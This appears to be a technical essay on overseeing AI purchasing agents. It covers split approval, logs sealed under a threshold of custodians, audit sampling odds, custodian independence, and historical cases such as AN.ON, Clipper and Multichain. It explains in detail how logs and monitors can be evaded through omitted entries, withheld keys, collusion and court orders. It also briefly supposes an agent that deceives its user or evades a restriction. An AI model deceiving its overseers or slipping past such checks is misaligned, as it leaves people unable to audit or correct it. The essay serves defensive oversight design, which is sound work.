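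Splitting approval takes little work because the custodians only have to agree on individual actions, such as payments above a limit. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, keeps the keys and rules off the agent's machine, so someone who takes over the agent doesn't gain the power to approve its actions. Approvers have to see some of what they are judging, but perhaps not all of it. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system, in a few private pilots, that releases only the data an approval rule needs. For example, an approver can learn whether a payee is on an approved list without learning the payee's name. Split approval can stop a payment, but it gives the audit office no information about invoices the company has already paid.

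### Sealing the activity log

An activity log can be split among custodians, and many companies will have to keep one. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

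Such a log contains information a supplier would pay for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction behind each action, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the agent's permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to capture reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. For the purchasing agent, these traces could include rival bids, the highest price the company would accept, and notes on which invoices looked padded.

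Encrypting the log helps little if the wrong party has the key, and Oswal points out that the party under audit holds it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives a separate key for each entry from one master secret, so an auditor can read three entries out of a thousand without seeing the rest. The full recorder adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. But the operator holds the master secret and decides which keys to hand over, so a bribed operator could withhold the keys to the padded invoices.

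The company can instead give the key to the custodians, using a design that combines published components. The best place to encrypt is a gateway that the agent's operator doesn't control and that every order, email and payment has to pass through. For each action, the gateway writes an entry and encrypts it with a fresh key. It then encrypts that key with the custodians' joint public key and deletes the unencrypted copy. If the operator's machine did the encryption, the operator could keep the fresh keys and give them to the supplier as receipts.

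The gateway also publishes a fingerprint of each entry so that nobody can change the log unnoticed. It should compute the fingerprint from the encrypted entry. Oswal's system computes it from the readable data, which lets an auditor check whether a candidate entry is the right one. But the supplier knows its own invoices and could test its guesses the same way, as it could with the published check values for shares.

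The company must set a rule for opening entries before anyone asks to open one. The rule might allow openings after a random draw, a written complaint, or a mismatch between the log and the bank's records. To open an entry, the audit office writes an order that names the entry and the reason. It publishes a commitment to the order, a string that hides the text but lets the office prove later what the order said. The custodians check the order against the rule. Any two of them then apply their key shares to that entry's encrypted key, and the audit office combines the results, as in the earlier ElGamal example. No single custodian sees the entry, and the other entries stay sealed.

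The company can also delete old entries. In aiAuthZ, the chain of fingerprints can still be verified after the encrypted contents are gone. If nobody has kept a copy, deletion limits how long the custodians have to withstand pressure.

### What surveillance warrants teach about openings

Kroll, Felten and Boneh designed a similar procedure for surveillance warrants, which Felten outlined in *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A data source such as a phone company holds records, an investigator wants one of them, and a court authorises access. The investigator can't read a record until the court has published a sealed order for it. Only the court and the investigator know which record the order covers. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it but can't change its contents.

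In their scheme, even the data source does not necessarily learn which record the investigator read. The purchasing company needs the same secrecy if the cloud provider stores its log, because the supplier could pay the provider to reveal which entries the audit office opened. The evaluator and the regulator can open an entry without the provider's key share, and the audit office can hide its choice from the provider by downloading a whole month of sealed entries.

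The public record is necessary because decryption by itself leaves no trace. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li and colleagues, gives the key to a trustee that records every request, because anyone who holds a key alone can use it secretly. The trustee is an enclave, which took about 5.5 milliseconds per decryption with 300,000 entries in the log. The paper lets the enclave hold only part of the key in case it fails. In the company's design, the custodians act as the trustee by refusing to use their shares until the sealed order is public. Two custodians who collude can still decrypt anything without a public record.

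*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* argues that detecting abuse is enough to deter mass surveillance. Detection is a weaker deterrent here because the supplier may need to open only one entry.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on the public record. It responds to a complaint by US judge Stephen Smith that courts forget about sealed surveillance orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. In its design, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it along with the seal's expiry date, and the public can ask for the document on that date. The agency that uses the order posts a commitment to its data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, without revealing the contents of either. An audit office could similarly prove that each opening followed the company's rule.

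Even posting a commitment can reveal information. Frankle and colleagues worry that in a low-crime area, criminals might change their behaviour once they learn that a particular judge has approved any surveillance. They suggest that a higher court could post the commitment instead. Opening an entry right after a suspicious deal could reveal that a report had been made, just as a sudden inquiry could. To prevent this, the company could open the same number of entries every Friday and count those opened because of a complaint towards the total.

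### What a random sample catches

If the custodians open each entry with probability p, they miss a given violation with probability 1 − p. They catch at least one of m violations with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

| Violations in the log | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one, opening 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| Chance of catching at least one, opening 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

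A small sample will therefore probably catch a supplier who pads invoices every week but miss one who does it once. A longer log adds to the auditor's workload but doesn't change the odds of detection.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor recognises only half, the effective sample is 0.5 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of 50 falls to 22 percent. Many violations also become visible only over several steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat a sequence of actions as the unit of harm, and a padded invoice may look normal until someone compares it with the order. The custodians may therefore have to open whole deals. If the 50 violations all belong to five deals, opening 1 percent of deals has only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of them.

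The draw has to take place after the gateway publishes the fingerprints, because an operator who knew which entries would be opened could keep violations out of them. To keep anyone from steering the draw, each custodian can commit to a secret random number. Once all have committed, they reveal the numbers and add them modulo a fixed number. The result is random if at least one custodian chose honestly. A custodian who dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its number, so the other two should hold shares of it. A public formula then turns the result into a list of entries to open, which anyone can check.

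The audit office may also want to pick out suspicious deals using criteria the operator doesn't know. Tax authorities have the same problem, and Kroll proposed a solution in a talk at CITP. The authority commits to its secret selection method in advance. Taxpayers can then verify that it used that method on them, and a court can examine the method later.

A sample can contain only what is in the log. If the operator leaves out all 50 violations, sampling at any rate will catch none of them. Fingerprints and signatures don't help, because they can check only entries that were written. Zhao cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. Linking the entries with fingerprints exposed none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

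The custodians should therefore sample from a list the operator doesn't write, such as the bank's record of payments, and ask for the matching log entries. A missing entry is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

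### How quickly harm happens, and who is under suspicion

A sealed log is a poor defence against harm that happens quickly. If auditors sample 1 percent of entries, the first violation they catch is, on average, the hundredth. If each padded invoice costs the company €500, it has lost about €50,000 by then, plus whatever it pays before the log is next opened on Friday. The company may be able to recover that money, but some actions are irreversible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a deleted backup, where the data is gone before anyone reads the log. It proposes that a varied group of AI validators judge each action before it takes effect. Human approvers could do this instead, but they would slow the agent down, and the paper warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving carelessly. Split approval therefore seems best reserved for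 actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

Some content is too sensitive for split approval, because the approvers see at least part of what they approve. With a sealed log, the custodians see nothing, but the overseer can read every entry it opens. If the overseer should learn only totals, the agents can send their reports as shares. Frankle and colleagues tested this for court statistics. Each judge splits a figure into twelve shares, one for each regional appeals court, and can then go offline. A simulation on one computer added up the figures of 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, not counting the time to deliver the shares. All twelve courts must take part, but the figures stay secret as long as one court is honest. Counting how many judges exceeded a given limit took longer, tens of minutes for large groups. A company with many agents could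 use such a count to open the reports about a supplier only after several agents had named it.

A total doesn't help if someone has to judge the content of each negotiation. If no single organisation may see that content, the custodians would have to run the monitor on shares of it, which takes much more computing.

The choice also depends on whether the agent's operator is a suspect. A merely careless operator can run the gateway and write the log, and the quorum then mainly keeps outsiders from reading it. An operator who may be taking the supplier's money can tamper with anything that starts on the agent's machine, for instance by changing the agent's instructions so that it doesn't report. Running the monitor on shares doesn't help if the operator feeds it false activity. If the operator is a suspect, a separate team or an outside company has to run the gateway, and the bank has to refuse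 payments that lack the required approvals. The supplier would then gain little by bribing the operator to keep the agent quiet, because the log would record the deals whether or not the agent reported them.

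## Checking whether cloud providers, developers and evaluators are independent

The scheme is designed so that the supplier must win over two of the purchasing company's three custodians to read a report. This protection can fail if the evaluator is a small firm that rents its server from the cloud provider, which is also a custodian. An employee of the provider who can read that server's memory has the evaluator's share as well as the provider's own, so the supplier needs to bribe only one person.

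*CoVault* (2022), a system for analysing personal data with multiparty computation, requires the parties to have independent roots of trust. Breaking into one party should not make it easier to break into another. A common cause is an event that compromises several custodians at once, such as an attack on a shared host, a flaw in shared software or a court order.

Even an unlikely common cause can add more risk than all the independent losses combined. If each of three custodians has a 5 percent chance of losing its share in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least two lose theirs is about 0.7 percent. Adding a 1 percent chance that a shared host exposes two shares at once raises the total to about 1.7 percent. The company could recruit two more custodians and require three of the five to open a report. That would cut the risk to about 0.1 percent if the custodians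 were independent, but only to about 1.1 percent if three of them used the shared host. The company would do better to keep its three custodians and move the evaluator to another host, which would bring the risk back to about 0.7 percent.

### Five questions for each custodian

An auditor can look for common causes by asking five questions about every custodian. The answers below for the purchasing company are invented but plausible.

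| Question | Cloud provider | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or pays it? | Shareholders and customers, including the company | The company | The state |
| Who hosts its machine? | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | The regulator |
| Who writes and updates its code? | The agent's developer | The agent's developer | The agent's developer |
| Who administers its accounts? | Its own staff | Its own staff | An IT contractor |
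| Who would suffer if it colluded? | The provider, if customers left | The evaluator, which lives by its reputation | The officials involved, if anyone found out |

Hosting, code and accounts can all give someone access to a share, so the auditor checks those rows for any person or organisation that can reach enough shares to open a report. The cloud provider can reach two, and the agent's developer can reach all three, because it could send every custodian an update that copies the share to an address it chooses. The company planned for a coercer to need two accomplices, but either organisation alone would be enough.

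Paying the evaluator's bills doesn't let the company read the evaluator's share, but it does let the company pressure the evaluator by threatening to stop. The last question is what would make a custodian refuse to give in to pressure. A custodian is a poor choice if many people could pressure it and it would lose little by giving in, even if nobody else can access its machine.

The auditor also has to decide how far to trace each answer. The regulator's contractor may also look after the evaluator's accounts, and nearly everyone uses processors from a few manufacturers. Thomson (2022) offers a rule for this in *Questions about Collusion*, part of a discussion about measuring advertising privately at the W3C, the web standards body. Thomson would insist on diversity mainly among direct suppliers, such as those who write the multiparty computation software or run the cloud service. A shared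 processor or operating system is less worrying because any of its many other users might discover an attack. Thomson makes an exception for attacks aimed specifically at the system in question, and a supplier trying to hide its invoices would probably attempt one.

### Why rival clouds might refuse to collude

Designers often avoid these questions by choosing competitors. *SOCI+* (2023), a toolkit for computing on encrypted numbers, calls it practical to assume that servers from two competing cloud companies won't collude. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for searching private documents, repeats the reasons Microsoft researchers gave in 2011 for assuming that parties won't collude. Collusion may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into the two systems separately may have no opportunity to combine what they find.

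*MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how competition is supposed to keep two cloud companies from colluding. The scheme gives each company shares of a customer's data. If one passes its shares to the other, it also gives a competitor evidence of a data leak. The competitor could use privacy law to have it punished and then take its customers. Since each company faces this risk, neither wants to be the first to hand over its shares.

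This is a good reason for a curious cloud company not to approach its rival, but it is less persuasive when someone else organises the collusion. The supplier could buy a share from each cloud separately, without either learning that the other had sold. If two companies exchanged shares simultaneously, each would have evidence against the other but could not use it without admitting its own part. A coercer could also provide the coordination that the Microsoft researchers thought separate attackers might lack.

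Deng and colleagues treat each company as a single actor that cares about its market share, but the supplier can bribe an individual engineer. Suppose exposure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cost the cloud company €50 million. The company's expected loss is €50,000. The engineer would not bear most of that loss and might accept a much smaller bribe.

The chance of exposure may well be small. Thomson points out that collusion between such servers leaves no public trace, so discovery depends on each operator's internal practices. An outside audit can check that an operator reviews code changes and logs access to its keys, which makes collusion harder to hide but doesn't prevent it. Thomson thinks the most effective step is to reduce what the operators stand to gain, by choosing ones with little use for the data and by giving the system less of it. For example, the purchasing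 agent could report only a deal number and a one-digit code and leave the rest in the sealed log.

A cloud company may also have a use for the data. Thomson wrote in 2022 that every major cloud operator had a substantial interest in advertising, and the proposed system would protect advertising data. He thought the operators would probably value their cloud business more, although this depended on the risk of getting caught.

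In the same W3C group, Kleber (2022) asked whether two helpers who must not collude also need two cloud providers who must not collude. The group had been comparing multiparty computation with enclaves, and one participant had argued that anyone who used Amazon's enclaves had to trust Amazon, since an attacker with physical access might defeat them. Kleber replied that the helpers' machines must also be hosted somewhere, so a fair comparison would require the same suspicion of their hosts.

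*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) argues that machines in one cloud company's data centre do not provide distributed trust, even if each party has its own account, because a malicious employee could read the memory of both. Parties who all trust one cloud company could let it do the computation directly and avoid the overhead of multiparty computation. The paper also notes that the protocols send many messages back and forth, so they run faster when the machines are close together, ideally on the same rack. This is why designers keep returning to putting the machines in one data centre, and why a company in a hurry will be tempted to move separated hosts back together.

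### One administrator, one programmer

Using hosts that would never collude doesn't help if one organisation has the passwords to all of them. A survey of existing systems by Dauterman and colleagues found several versions of this problem. Some companies that look after cryptocurrency divide each signing key among several secure hardware modules, but a single company installs and maintains all the modules, and its customers can't check that it divided the keys. Firms such as Blockdaemon run machines for many participants in shared ledgers, so someone who broke into one such firm could control a significant fraction of a ledger's machines.

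The code question applies even to an organisation that openly runs all the servers. *Synopsis* (Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets journalists follow trends in donated WhatsApp messages. Each donor's app turns a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sends shares of that list to several servers. A journalist submits a topic and learns roughly how many messages match it. The servers never see the messages, and the protocol has malicious security as long as one server is honest. In a test with 34,024 Hindi messages, a query took about 30 seconds.

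The organisation that collects the donations runs all these servers. It wants to be able to tell donors, "We do not, and cannot, misuse your data", and to have less to lose in a leak or a subpoena. Splitting the data protects stored messages from an intruder or employee who reaches only one server, but not from the organisation as a whole. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that one organisation controls all the code and could change it to regain access to future messages. They also warn against copying the design where the messaging company itself takes part, because the company's incentives would be very different.

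The purchasing company has a similar problem if the agent's developer supplies software to all three custodians. Commissioning a separate program for each custodian would be expensive, and the programs would still have to work together. Dauterman and colleagues instead propose making changes to the program visible. Each custodian runs the program in an enclave, which attests to the program's fingerprint and keeps a log of every earlier version. Users compare the fingerprints from all the custodians with the published source code. If a custodian runs a different program, users get evidence they can show others. Users can obtain the correct fingerprint as long as at least one custodian is honest.

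This lets users detect a substitution, provided someone reads the published code. A developer who can issue updates could still hide a back door in the source, and Dauterman and colleagues concede that it might be very hard to find. They suggest that a developer with highly sensitive data might give up the power to update the program. But then nobody could fix a security flaw. A reasonable compromise for the purchasing company would be to let the developer write updates but have each custodian install them separately, after the evaluator has had time to read them.

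### Clouds and developers with money in each other

Competition between cloud providers gives little protection if they own stakes in the same AI developer. US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They found that the cloud providers held equity stakes and rights to a share of the developers' revenue, that the developers had promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' cloud services, and that the partners exchanged sensitive technical and business information.

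The financial ties between these companies have since grown. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025, OpenAI also signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon. That month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Because every funding round changes the ownership stakes, an auditor needs the figures for the day the company appoints its custodians.

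These ties hardly matter when a report is about a parts supplier's padded invoices, but they matter a great deal when it is about the agent itself, for example that it deceived its user or evaded a restriction. Suppose the agent runs on Anthropic's model and the custodians are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because they compete in the cloud market, each could gain customers by exposing a rival's leak, as Deng and colleagues expect. But all three have also invested in Anthropic and could lose money if the public stopped trusting it, so they share a reason to keep the report quiet.

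For reports about a developer's model, the company should therefore treat a cloud provider as on the developer's side if it has a large stake in the developer or a large contract with it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, at most one such provider should have a share. The developer's business partners then could not open the report by themselves, though a custodian could still sell its share.

Evaluators need the same scrutiny. In September 2026, some AI developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could see much that ordinary evaluators can't. Whether they could also be independent custodians depends on who pays them and who lets them in. A developer that chooses the evaluator, pays its fees and can cancel its access could use any of these powers to pressure it, even without obtaining its key share. If the evaluator keeps its share on the developer's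 network, the developer's administrators may also be able to copy it.

A contract could remove some of these means of influence. The developer could pay several years in advance, give up the right to cancel, and let the regulator or another outside body choose the evaluator. The evaluator would keep its share on its own machine, outside the building. Developers could also pay into a common fund so that no single developer controlled an evaluator's income, although they might all prefer lenient evaluators. As long as the developer can end the arrangement at will, an auditor should assume that the developer can influence the evaluator's share.

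### Signal's three clouds

Independent custodians are difficult to recruit. According to *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024), an application provider needs a partner that keeps its service secure and available, records what happens, recovers quickly from failures, has a good reputation among users, and keeps the provider itself out. Dauterman and colleagues report that even Meta, which used multiparty computation to measure the effect of advertisements, at first needed months to set up each new advertiser. Many cryptocurrency wallets avoid the difficulty by dividing a key only between the provider and the customer's device, according to Kaviani and colleagues. That wouldn't suit the purchasing company, because the customer's device may belong to the bribed operator.

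Signal, the encrypted messaging service, chose to divide secrets among machines rather than organisations. Its users lose their message history if they lose their phones, because only the phones have the decryption keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a backup system called SVR3. It uses three groups of servers, each with a different make of enclave in a different company's cloud: Intel's SGX at Microsoft, AMD's SEV-SNP at Google, and Amazon's own Nitro. Recovering a key requires all three groups, so the key stays secret as long as at least one remains secure.

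To recover a key, the user enters a PIN. Each group helps process the guess without learning whether it is right, and deletes its part of the secret after a fixed number of attempts. An attacker who controls two of the groups still needs the third for every guess. With a limit of ten guesses, the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of finding a random four-digit PIN.

In tests on a system built for 10 million users, storing or recovering a key took 365 milliseconds on average. About 30 percent of that time was spent checking the enclaves' attestations, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the servers. The fifteen servers cost $2,110 a month, or a quarter of a cent per user per year. A company with a few dozen agents wouldn't get that low price per user, because the same servers would still cost about $25,000 a year. It could use fewer servers, but the enclaves keep their data only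 in memory, so a custodian with a single server would lose its shares whenever that server restarted.

SVR3 has three separate hosts, but Signal writes the code and administers the accounts for all three. Signal relies on the enclaves to keep its own staff out. Before sending anything, a user's app checks each enclave's program against a fingerprint built into the app, and it disconnects if they don't match. To change the program, Signal has to release a new version of the app with a new fingerprint. Each app then moves its own secret to the new servers. A release takes about 90 days to reach all users, and Signal has to keep the old servers running until then.

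Kaviani and colleagues object that enclaves leak. An application provider with full access to its rented machines might exploit a leak to regain control of everything. Connell and colleagues accept that attackers will sometimes break one make of enclave, but they think it unlikely that anyone will break all three before Signal can replace the first. That seems a reasonable assumption about the hardware. However, the programs inside the enclaves are all built from a single codebase, Signal's public repository *SecureValueRecovery2*, so a flaw in that code could affect all three clouds at once.

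In July 2024, an initial version was serving millions of users while Signal was still deploying the full system. An audit office would have to change one of the design's priorities before copying it. Signal would rather discard every secret in the system than leak one. A user who still has a phone can make a new backup from the app's copy of the secret. A report of padded invoices may have no other copy, and the supplier would benefit if the custodians discarded it. The audit office has to protect its reports against destruction as well as disclosure, so requiring all three custodians would suit it less well than it suits Signal.

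### Letting the user open the accounts

Flock deals with the administrator differently. The user's app, instead of the application provider, opens accounts with two or more cloud companies and installs the custodians' programs there. The provider runs the remaining custodian on its own server and has no password for the cloud accounts. To share a signing key, for example, the app gives one part to each cloud and one to the provider, and they produce signatures together.

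A permanent machine for every user in every cloud would be far too expensive. Flock therefore uses serverless computing, in which the cloud starts a program when a request arrives and charges only for the time it runs. Such programs can't normally accept connections from one another, so the provider operates a relay between them. The programs encrypt their messages end to end, so the provider can't read them, though it can block them or see how long they are.

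Kaviani and colleagues compared Flock with a conventional arrangement of permanent servers. Flock's latency was 5 percent higher on average and 28 percent higher for signing, which needs many messages. Starting a program after an idle period added about one second at Amazon and two at Google. Flock cost 2.27 times as much as permanent servers working at full capacity and 23 percent more than servers at half capacity, but it was cheaper when the permanent servers would have been mostly idle. A joint signature cost about 0.02 cents, while decryption cost almost a cent and used some 60 megabytes of traffic for a short key. These delays and costs would be acceptable for an audit office that opens a batch of log entries once a week.

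The provider pays for the users' cloud accounts, which may be a security risk. The clouds already let one account pay for another without having access to it, but Kaviani and colleagues suspect that a paying customer could call the cloud's support staff and persuade them to grant access. They would prefer the clouds to rule this out strictly. In the meantime, the provider can issue each user a virtual payment card with a spending limit, so that its own account isn't linked to the user's. The purchasing company could pay for its evaluator's server in the same way.

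The provider also still controls much of the code. It distributes the app and stores the packaged programs that the app installs in the clouds. Flock assumes the app can be trusted because its source is public and outsiders examine it. If they missed a malicious update, the app could send every share to the provider.

For AI oversight, the larger difficulty is that Flock is designed for a trusted user. If the audit office were the user, the agent's developer couldn't open reports without the office's knowledge. But an office employee who could sign in to all the accounts could collect all the shares and sell them. Flock protects the data's owner from the service provider, whereas the purchasing company also needs protection from people on its own side. Kaviani and colleagues also limit Flock to computations on public data or data with a single owner, so several companies couldn't use it to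 count their complaints about the same supplier.

Flock was a research prototype. In *IBM and UC Berkeley paper shows how to enable the seamless deployment*, IBM Research said the next step was adoption in real applications.

### Multichain's one cloud account

Multichain shows what can happen when nobody asks who administers the accounts. It was a bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. Users locked coins at addresses Multichain controlled and received equivalent coins on another chain. Multichain divided the keys to those addresses among several computers, called nodes, which signed withdrawals together. An attacker was supposed to need access to several nodes to steal the coins.

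Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, into custody in May 2023. In early July, more than $100 million left the bridge in withdrawals that the company could not explain, and Multichain closed a week later. The team then announced that all the node servers had been running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and that police had confiscated his computers and phones. It did not identify who had moved the money.

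If that account is accurate, the threshold offered no protection against anyone who could sign in as Zhaojun, and the rest of the team could not take over when he disappeared because they had no access to the servers. The cryptography may still have worked as designed. The nodes were separate computers with separate key shares, and a user who inspected the protocol would have found nothing wrong. But an auditor who checked the login and invoice for each node would probably have found the same name on all of them.

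## Courts, governments and regulators as custodians

Choosing custodians that would never take a bribe doesn't protect their shares from court orders, because honest organisations obey the law. Custodians are usually expected not to collude because collusion is risky or shameful. A cloud company that passes its share to a rival, for example, gives that rival evidence of the leak. These deterrents don't apply when the company obeys a warrant, since it has done nothing wrong and its customers may never hear of it.

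A custodian may also underestimate what it gives up when it hands over its share. The share reveals nothing by itself, so the custodian may see little reason to contest an order for it. If the order is secret, the custodian can't ask the others whether they have received one too. A court could then collect two shares from two honest organisations, each believing the report was still safe.

The supplier in the purchasing example can't issue orders itself, but it can sue if the company cancels its contract over the padded invoices, and it may then ask the court for the evidence behind the cancellation. The court could order the audit office to request an opening, so the supplier may not need to approach the custodians. US federal law also lets a party to a foreign lawsuit seek evidence from people and companies in the United States. Some orders are legitimate, such as one obtained by a prosecutor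 who needs to read the report to investigate invoice fraud. The custodians' rule for openings should therefore state in advance which court orders count as grounds and give the company's lawyers time to object.

### An anonymity service under court order

The German anonymity service AN.ON divided information among servers, much as the purchasing company divides a report. A program called JAP sent users' web traffic through a chain of servers called mixes. The first mix had the user's address and the last had the address of the site she was visiting, so nobody could connect the two without information from both mixes. The Register's *Net anonymity service un-backdoored* (2003) lists the partners as Dresden University of Technology, the Free University of Berlin and the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

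The separation was weaker than this list suggests, because most users relied on a default chain in which the Dresden university ran every mix, according to the partners' own account, *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003).

In June 2003, police in the state of Hesse asked AN.ON for the address of a user in a child pornography case, but it kept no such records. An officer asked whether it could start recording visitors to a particular web address, and the Dresden staff said it could if a judge ordered it. The partners decided to comply with valid orders and wrote a logging function into the mix software.

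Germany's federal criminal police took over the case and telephoned the data protection authority on 30 June. Four days later they faxed it an order from a Frankfurt court. The order required information about all traffic until 2 October through an internet address that JAP users shared. Only the police's covering letter named the site under investigation. The court also based the order on the wrong law, using provisions for obtaining records that already exist. The authority had told the police that they needed the provisions on future surveillance, which apply only to a list of specified crimes.

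The authority complained to a higher court at once, but the complaint did not suspend the order. The partners therefore read the order together with the letter and began logging visits to that one site. They didn't warn their users. EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups, reported that the authority believed it was forbidden to warn them.

But AN.ON published its source code, and outside programmers found the new "crime detection" function. *Popular Net anonymity service back-doored* (Greene, 2003) reported the logging on 20 August. Bäumler and colleagues later called the partners' silence a mistake.

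The higher court had suspended the order on 11 July. The authority did not receive the decision until 26 August, with a note attributing the delay to a "technical mistake". By then AN.ON had logged one visit, made after the suspension. The partners switched off the logging and refused to hand over the record. On Saturday 30 August, police went to the home of the Dresden institute's director with a search warrant from the lower court. The authority's press release, *German Police proceeds against anonymity service* (Independent Centre for Privacy Protection, 2003), explained that surrendering the record was the only way to avoid a search of the institute.

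On 15 September the higher court ruled that the original order had no legal basis, but the police already had the record. EDRi's *Legal victory for German anonymiser AN.ON* (2003) also reports the ruling. The partners' complaint against the search warrant was still pending when Bäumler and colleagues wrote that month.

Having a regulator among the partners helped, because it knew the law, contested the order immediately and won. But it could not stop the logging while the case was pending, and a court ruling can't undo what the police have already learned. The order was addressed only to the regulator, but the university carried it out because the partners acted together. The purchasing company's custodians should agree that each will answer only the orders addressed to it, and only with its own share.

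The public source code alerted outsiders when the operators felt unable to speak, but only because the order required new code. A custodian can hand over a share it already stores without changing its code, so outsiders would have no change to find.

In 2006, investigators seized a computer belonging to the project in what appeared to be a wider operation against anonymity services. The authority learned of this on 11 September, after making its own enquiries, and needed two more days to get a copy of the seizure order. A custodian that keeps its server in someone else's building could lose its share in the same way, without a chance to object.

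### Two halves of a key in one government

Ten years before the AN.ON case, the US government proposed splitting keys between custodians so that police could listen to encrypted telephone calls. The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993 (ACM, 1994). Manufacturers would voluntarily build an encryption chip called Clipper into their devices, and the government would store the keys in escrow until someone with legal authority asked for them.

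Each chip had its own key, made by comparing two strings of bits and writing a 1 wherever they differed. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one string and a division of the Treasury held the other, and neither string alone revealed anything about the key. With every call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police who tapped the line could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their strings, and rebuild the chip's key to decrypt the call.

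Critics replied that both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would use the keys, and the National Security Agency, which had developed the system. The split would stop a burglar or a dishonest clerk in one agency, but both agencies answered to the same president. The agencies would also rely on investigators to certify that they had legal authority before releasing keys, so they wouldn't check a judge's reasoning. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore wrote that a later system could use private escrow agents.

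*A Milestone in Encryption Control* gives several explanations for why the government eventually gave up on key escrow: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges to encryption rules, disagreement between the White House and Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Few people outside government bought Clipper devices, so nobody learned how the two agencies would have behaved under pressure.

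Clipper also released too much at once, because anyone with a chip's key could decrypt every recorded call made with that chip, including calls outside the dates of the wiretap order. The purchasing company's log uses a new key for each entry, so custodians can answer an order by helping to decrypt only one entry. They should keep their key shares in hardware that can use a share but won't export it. Otherwise a broadly worded order could force them to hand over the shares themselves, which would expose the whole log.

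### Orders that reach abroad

The company generally cannot put a share beyond the reach of US courts by storing it abroad with an American cloud provider. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. Congress passed the law while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails held in Ireland. A US warrant can therefore reach a share on an American provider's server in Frankfurt, and the court can forbid the provider to tell its customer. The Act may also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States.

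Signal's backup system uses three clouds, but all three belong to American companies. The system relies on its enclaves to ensure that those companies have no readable data to hand over. The CLOUD Act doesn't itself require providers to be able to decrypt what they store, so the purchasing company's evaluator could reduce the risk of using an American cloud by encrypting its stored share with a key kept on its own premises.

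British law can go further and require a company to build the ability to decrypt. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the means of complying with later warrants. These notices can apply to companies and actions outside the United Kingdom. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the government doesn't publish such notices and that recipients are under gagging orders.

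Apple received one in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. It concerned data that customers worldwide store on iCloud, including data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that gives only users the keys. The government argued that it would still need a warrant to read any individual's data. Apple withdrew the feature from the UK instead of weakening it.

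The US government objected to the notice's effect on Americans, and in September 2025 the Home Office issued a new one limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's challenge the following month because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The judges rejected her argument that even this confirmation would damage national security (Administrative Court Blog, *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press*, 2026). They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Until then, the notice remains in force and British customers can't use the feature (TechRadar, *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor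 order*).

The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) also shows how little a company in this position can disclose. The government first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. In September 2026 the tribunal held one part of its hearing without the campaign groups that brought a parallel case, and another without Apple. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that the British government had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress. Official British confirmation came about 22 months after the first reported notice, although journalists had the story within weeks.

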